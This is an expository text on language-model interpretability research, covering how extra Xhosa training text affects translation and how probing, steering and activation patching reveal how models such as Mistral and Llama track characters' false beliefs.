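If a model already has a shared space, training it on more text in a language should be enough to improve its translation of that language. Brinton and colleagues tested this with Xhosa, a South African language that is scarce in most training corpora. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and a smaller model, TinyAya-3B, on 100 million tokens of text. One version of the text was 80 percent Xhosa and the rest English, French and German, with no deliberate pairing. The other consisted entirely of Xhosa sentences paired with their English translations. The table gives BLEU scores for prompts that included examples.

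| Model and direction | Before | Separate texts | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Xhosa to English | 16.84 | 24.81 | 24.88 |
| TinyAya, Xhosa to English | 23.46 | 26.64 | 27.80 |
| Llama, English to Xhosa | 1.39 | 2.49 | 4.25 |
| TinyAya, English to Xhosa | 2.47 | 4.00 | 3.79 |

Training on separate texts improved Llama's translation from Xhosa into English 99 percent as much as training on sentence pairs did. This is the best evidence in the study, because the researchers changed the training text and measured the effect. The gain of 8 points is also too large to dismiss as a side effect of further training, since training on German instead raised the score by 2.3 points and training on Thai hardly changed it.

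In the other direction, into Xhosa, training on separate texts improved Llama's scores only 38 percent as much as training on pairs did, and all the scores stayed very low. This may be surprising, because reading 80 million tokens of Xhosa gives a model practice in predicting Xhosa. BLEU is unreliable at such low scores, particularly for a language with long, complex words, but the result gives little support to the idea that a model can learn to write a language well from text in that language and then simply connect it to the shared space.

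Neither kind of text consistently improved translation for German and Thai, which Llama could already translate much better. Sentence pairs even lowered the English-to-Thai score from 15.2 to 10.3.

### What bilingual text may still contribute

The Xhosa result may seem to conflict with the removal experiments because the two studies intervened at different stages of training. Shao and colleagues removed bilingual text before training began, and found that a small amount of it accounted for about half of a model's translation score. Brinton and colleagues started with a finished model that could already translate some Xhosa. Their hypothesis covers only such models, and they say that pretraining may need parallel data for the shared representations to form.

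In Qorib and colleagues' experiment, Indonesian sentences without translations helped the model translate into English, but far less than sentence pairs did. For Llama and Xhosa, the two kinds of text helped almost equally. This may be because Llama had already learned most of the necessary connections between the languages from bilingual pages and needed only more Xhosa vocabulary and grammar to use with them. The difference could also come from Llama's larger size and much greater amount of training, or from any incidental translations in the Xhosa text.

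Patching could help settle the matter, but nobody appears to have tried Dumas and colleagues' averaging test on a model trained without bilingual documents. If an average of the German and English vectors for "book" still worked as well as either one alone, separate texts in each language would be enough to build the shared space, and bilingual pages would mostly teach a model to switch languages. If the average failed but whole sentences still matched, bilingual pages would be necessary for connecting individual words.

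## What happens inside a model when it tracks a belief

Answers alone could not show whether OLMo 2 13B confused Marta with David or represented them separately and failed to use the difference. Probes and patching, which researchers applied to translation, can help distinguish these cases.

### Reading beliefs from attention heads

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked inside Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, for separate representations of what is true and what a character believes. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. They added a statement to the end of each story, for example that the pitcher contains almond milk. This statement is true in both versions, but Noor would agree with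 it only if she had seen the swap.

They recorded the output of every attention head at the last token and trained two probes on each head. One had to tell whether the statement was true, and the other whether Noor would believe it. Each probe calculates a probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

where x is the head's output and training sets the numbers w and b. Many heads revealed whether the statement was true, the best with 97.8 percent accuracy. Most heads revealed nothing about the character's belief, but a group in the middle layers did, and the best of these reached 78.3 percent. A head that registered only the truth would score 50 percent on the character's belief, because the two agree in half of the cases.

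A third kind of probe had to identify both at once, choosing among four combinations. Its best accuracy was 79.0 percent, slightly higher than for the character's belief alone. This is odd because the four-way task is harder, and guessing would get only 25 percent right. A possible reason is that some heads contain two separate facts, whether the statement is true and whether Noor saw the swap. If the four combinations of these facts are the corners of a square, a straight line can cut off any one corner, which is all the four-way probe needs. But Noor's belief depends on which diagonal a corner lies on, and no straight line can separate the corners on one diagonal from those on the other. These heads may therefore contain both facts without combining them into Noor's belief. Probes that can draw curved boundaries were generally more accurate, which fits this explanation.

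In *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) compared models of many types and sizes. Probes read characters' beliefs more accurately from larger models and from models trained further after pretraining. The wording of the prompt also considerably affected accuracy, so a single accuracy figure is a poor measure of how robust a model's representation is.

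### From reading a belief to changing the answer

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the later layers may not use it. For example, a probe on one head in Mistral correctly identified the character's belief in 76.2 percent of false-belief cases, yet the model answered only 33 percent of false-belief questions correctly. The prompts differed, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but the gap is large. The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein therefore proposed in 2024 that an internal state should count as a belief only if, among other things, the model uses it.

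To test for use, Zhu and colleagues altered 16 heads while the model answered questions:

new output = old output + α × σ × θ

Here θ is a direction taken from a probe, σ is how much the head's output normally varies along that direction, and α sets the strength of the push. The table shows the percentage of questions that Mistral answered correctly and the percentage of stories for which it got both versions right.

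| Direction of the push | True belief | False belief | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Character believes the statement | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Statement is untrue | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| Character believes it and it is untrue | 85 | 66 | 58 |

For instance, the push in the last row changed Mistral's answer about Ravi, a farmer who doesn't see a monkey eat his ripe mangoes. The model first answered that Ravi believed the branch was bare. After the push, it answered that he believed the mangoes were still there.

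The direction for the character's belief had no effect by itself. The direction that worked points to the case where the statement is untrue and the character missed the change. It may have worked by making the model treat every character as someone who missed something, which would also explain why accuracy on true beliefs fell. The results for another model, DeepSeek-7B, look very much like this. Its accuracy rose from 47 to 74 percent on false beliefs and fell from 73 to 63 percent on true ones, while the share of stories where it got both versions right rose only from 37 to 38 percent.

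For Mistral that share nearly doubled, so the push did more than replace one kind of error with the other. But it may not have added any understanding of who saw what. Suppose the log-odds of the answer that fits a mistaken belief were −1 in the false-belief version and −4 in the true-belief version. Adding 2 to both would make them 1 and −2, and both answers would be right. The model would already have distinguished the two versions before the push, which would only have removed a bias towards answering with what is actually true.

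The directions also worked on other material. Those found with questions about beliefs raised Mistral's accuracy at predicting the actions of mistaken characters from 30 to 40 percent, and its false-belief score on a different set of stories from 63.8 to 71.0 percent. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed the same, so the affected heads matter for questions about beliefs and not for answering questions in general. Bortoletto and colleagues also improved models' answers by steering, but instead of probes they used the difference between a model's activations on contrasting prompts, much as Kouwenhoven and colleagues did to make their think vector.

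### Bob's beer and Carla's coffee

Steering shows that certain heads influence the answer, but not how the network gets from "Noor" to "oat milk". *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced this whole process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In one of the paper's stories, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model is asked what Bob believes the bottle contains. If it is asked what Bob believes the cup contains, the right answer is "unknown", because neither character knows what the other did.

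The model marks each character, object and drink by its order of appearance. Bob is the first character, the bottle the first object and beer the first drink, while Carla, the cup and coffee are all second. These markers, called ordering IDs, don't depend on the words, so if Bob were named David, he would get the same marker. The table shows how these IDs move through the network for the question about Bob's bottle.

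| Layers | Token | What the vector contains |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | "Bob" and "bottle" | First character; first object |
| 33–38 | "beer" | First character, first object, first drink |
| 34–52 | The colon after "Answer" | First drink |
| After 56 | The same colon | The word "beer" |

The question repeats "Bob" and "bottle", and the model copies their markers to the colon, where the answer begins. Attention heads then compare these markers with the ones stored at each drink. The match at "beer" retrieves the marker "first drink", and a second comparison, between layers 52 and 56, uses that marker to retrieve the word "beer" itself. Prakash and colleagues call each of these steps a lookback. The two steps are a bit like finding a shelf number in a library catalogue and then going to the shelf for the book.

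The comparison uses the normal arithmetic of attention. The weight that a head gives to an earlier token increases with the product of two vectors:

weight ∝ exp(q · k / √d)

The query q comes from the later token, the key k comes from the earlier one, and d is the number of entries in each. Real markers are spread over many numbers, but this example uses four. The first two mark the character and the last two mark the object, with (1, 0) for "first" and (0, 1) for "second". The key at "beer" is therefore (1, 0, 1, 0), and the key at "coffee" is (0, 1, 0, 1).

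| Question | Query | Match with "beer" | Match with "coffee" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob and the bottle | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Bob and the cup | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Bob and the cup, if Bob can see Carla | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 1 | 2 |

In the second row, neither drink matches on both counts, so there is nothing to retrieve. Prakash and colleagues' algorithm also finds no match in this case, though it leaves out how the model then produces "unknown". The third row adds Carla's marker to Bob's question.

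Storing markers beside the facts lets the model put off most of the work of answering "beer" until the question appears. The model processes the story first, and working out the answer to every possible question in advance would be wasteful.

### Patching the markers

The table of layers is based on patching experiments, each with 80 pairs of stories. In one experiment, the original question was about Carla's cup, so the answer was "coffee". In a second story, Carla and the cup came first and the drinks were different, so the answer to the same question was "tea". The researchers copied the vector at the colon from the second story into the first.

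When they copied the vector after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. At that stage the vector contained only "first drink", and the first drink in the original story was beer. Dumas and colleagues' "limone" arose in much the same way, because that copied vector also contained only half of an answer.

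Another experiment tested the markers at the drinks. The researchers reversed the order of the two sentences, then copied the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" from the reversed story to the same words in the original. This changed only the markers and left the words in place. The model then answered with the other drink, most reliably when the vectors were copied at layers 33 to 38.

In the most informative experiment, researchers changed the markers on the characters and objects. The hypothesis predicts no effect, because the drinks and the question would both receive the changed markers and still match, and the change did have little effect. But when the researchers kept the vectors at the drinks fixed, so that only the question received the changed markers, the model gave the other drink. A vague association between "Bob" and "beer" would not produce this pattern.

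Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which comes from a different developer, went through the same steps. Prakash and colleagues chose the three models because they answered over 80 percent of the questions correctly, and patched only stories a model had got right. So the experiments explain how good models succeed, but can't show what goes wrong in weaker ones, such as OLMo 2 13B Instruct, which answered 52.2 percent of these questions correctly.

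### When one character can see the other

The researchers then added two sentences to the story: "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." Bob should now know that the cup contains coffee, while Carla still knows nothing about the bottle.

Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback for this. The model attaches a marker to the sentence about who can see whom and copies it to the words that follow. At the question, the two copies match, and the model retrieves information about the person Bob can see, probably Carla's ordering ID. This is the addition in the third row of the table of matches.

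To test this, the researchers copied vectors from a story in which the character could see the other into one in which he couldn't. Replacing the vectors of the sentence about seeing changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the right drink, but only up to layer 23. Replacing those of the question and answer worked only after layer 31. Between those layers, neither replacement worked alone, but replacing both did, as one would expect if the two copies have to match there. It is less certain what the match brings back. Blocking attention from the sentence about seeing to earlier parts of the story lowered accuracy, which suggests that the model fetches something about Carla, but the result doesn't show what.

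This step is also more fragile than the other two. With three characters, three objects and three drinks, all three models could still answer questions about what each character had done, and Qwen used the same markers to do so. None of the models could consistently answer when characters could see one another.

Instruction training mattered most for this step too. After it, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 43.3 to 91.2 percent on stories with the sentences about seeing, and from 86.5 to 96.2 percent on stories without them. But the prompt stated that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or observe, so the trained model may just have been better at following that rule.

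Prakash and colleagues repeated some of the experiments on more natural stories from BigToM, which includes the story of Noor and her oat milk. Llama-3-70B-Instruct seemed to use the same kinds of markers at similar layers, but it stored them in different parts of the vectors than it did for the stories about Bob and Carla. The model may have one general method that it sets up separately for each kind of text, or it may have several similar methods, and the experiments don't show which.

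### Disturbing one weight in 100,000

Another approach is to damage a model and see which abilities it loses. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* on 14 models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, plus one larger model of a different design. The study later appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* as "How large language models encode theory-of-mind".

The researchers estimated how much each weight (a single trained parameter) affected the model's error on false-belief stories and their controls. They selected the most influential weights, except those that were also important for predicting ordinary web text, and set them to the average value of the other weights in the same part of the network. They changed at most 50 weights in a million, and in some models only two. Changing randomly chosen weights had no such effect.

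The table shows accuracy before and after the disturbance for some of the models. The stories are Kosinski's, but each kind of story is scored separately, so the scores can't be compared with his.

| Model | False belief about contents | Character looked inside | Average of eight story types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 66.0 → 32.0 | 42.0 → 50.0 | 61.7 → 49.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 87.5 → 96.0 | 41.0 → 17.0 | 60.8 → 51.7 |
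| Qwen2-7B | 50.0 → 52.5 | 75.0 → 40.0 | 64.7 → 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 18.5 → 54.5 | 58.0 → 45.5 | 38.3 → 38.1 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 74.0 → 73.0 | 50.5 → 41.0 | 61.8 → 63.4 |

The average scores mostly fell, but the models didn't all lose the same skill. Llama-3-8B got much worse at false beliefs, while its instruction-trained version got better at them but worse at recognising that a character who had looked inside a container knew its contents. The averages may also exaggerate the damage, because Wu and colleagues tried about 25 levels of disturbance on each model and reported the one that lowered the scores most, which tends to pick out chance dips as well as real ones.

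The models also became worse at repeating a passage word for word, especially a long one, and most scored lower on MMLU. Llama-3-8B's perplexity on ordinary text rose by about a fifth, from 6.14 to 7.46, although the researchers had tried to spare the weights that matter for language.

Many of the largest changes were in the parts of the network that produce queries and keys. All the models in the table except Jamba use rotary position embedding, which turns each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. After the turn, their match depends on the distance between the two tokens:

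match = qᵢ · R(j − i) kⱼ

where i and j are the positions and R is the rotation. The disturbed weights fed the strongest components of these vectors. Changing them weakened the attention that heads normally give to the first token of a text and redirected some of it elsewhere. One head that had attended to words such as "the" and "of" shifted towards commas. Jamba doesn't use this method of marking position, and its average score didn't fall.

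Damage to queries and keys should disrupt both lookbacks and copying, since both depend on matching the two. The results from Denghui Zhang's team fit a simple account, in which models need these weights to locate information in any text, whether or not it mentions anyone's beliefs. Zhang went further in an announcement by Stevens Institute of Technology, saying that models use patterns for tracking word positions to form internal "beliefs". Zhu and colleagues' steering was more selective, since it didn't change the MMLU score.

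### Binding names to facts, or understanding minds

To answer the question about Bob's bottle, a model must connect Bob, the bottle and the beer. Researchers call this binding. The model must make the same connections to answer "What did Bob put in the bottle?", a question that has nothing to do with minds. In 2024, Qin Dai and colleagues had described ordering IDs in work on how models bind things to their attributes in general.

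The story also contains no false beliefs. Carla has no belief about the bottle, which is easier for the model to handle than a false belief because it never has to keep an outdated fact separate from a current one. Only the BigToM stories required the model to do that, and the experiments on them were less complete. Binding is therefore the best-established part of the mechanism. The step from seeing to knowing, which is closest to theory of mind, failed with a third character.

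The case for something more begins with that same step. The sentence about Bob seeing Carla changed the model's answer about Bob but not its answer about Carla. In Mistral, directions found with questions about beliefs also affected predictions of what people would do. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of models that matter for theory of mind and for pragmatic reasoning, which means working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. They report evidence that the two abilities work together. Understanding a hint requires working out the speaker's intentions, so we would expect a model with a general understanding of people to use it for both. The result is weaker evidence against binding, because both kinds of task also require a model to keep track of who said and did what.

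The use of binding isn't evidence against theory of mind, since people presumably also remember who put what where with the same memory they use for other facts. The result would be a theory of mind if the model had general principles about how people come to know things and why they stay mistaken, but Prakash and colleagues' prompt supplied the most important of these.

It is also unclear whether a model represents a character's belief before anyone asks about it. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examined stories in which the contents of boxes change. Probes on Llama-3.1-70B found no consistent record of everything the boxes contained, and the researchers conclude that the model works out what a box contains only after the question. Zhu and colleagues also took their measurements after the model had read a statement about the belief. If models work out beliefs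 in the same way, the network may not represent Mary's ignorance of the mouldy crisps until a question brings it up. That could explain why GPT-4o said that she was unaware of the mould but did not use this when predicting what she would do.

Psychologists have a control that could help separate the two readings. In the false-photograph task, a camera takes a picture of an object, somebody moves the object, and a child has to say where the object is in the picture. Like John's belief, the photograph is out of date, but a photograph has no mind. In the early 1990s, researchers found that many autistic children who failed false-belief tasks passed this one, so people can have the ability to reason about an outdated picture without the ability to reason about a false belief.

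For a language model, researchers could write pairs of stories that differ only in whether John or a camera recorded where the book was. They could then patch activations from each story into the other, and disable the attention heads that matter for each. If the patches worked in both directions and disabling heads always impaired answers to both kinds of story equally, the model would be using one general method for outdated information. If disabling some heads impaired answers about John's belief but not about the photograph, that would be good evidence of a mechanism specific to minds.

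A second experiment could test how the model infers what John knows from what he sees or hears, with no rules stated in the prompt. In different stories, John might learn that the book was moved by watching through a window, getting a phone call from Mary or noticing the book in a transparent box. If the activations that made the model treat him as informed still had that effect when swapped between stories, the model would have a general representation of what John knows. If they worked only in their own kind of story, the model would be relying on separate rules.
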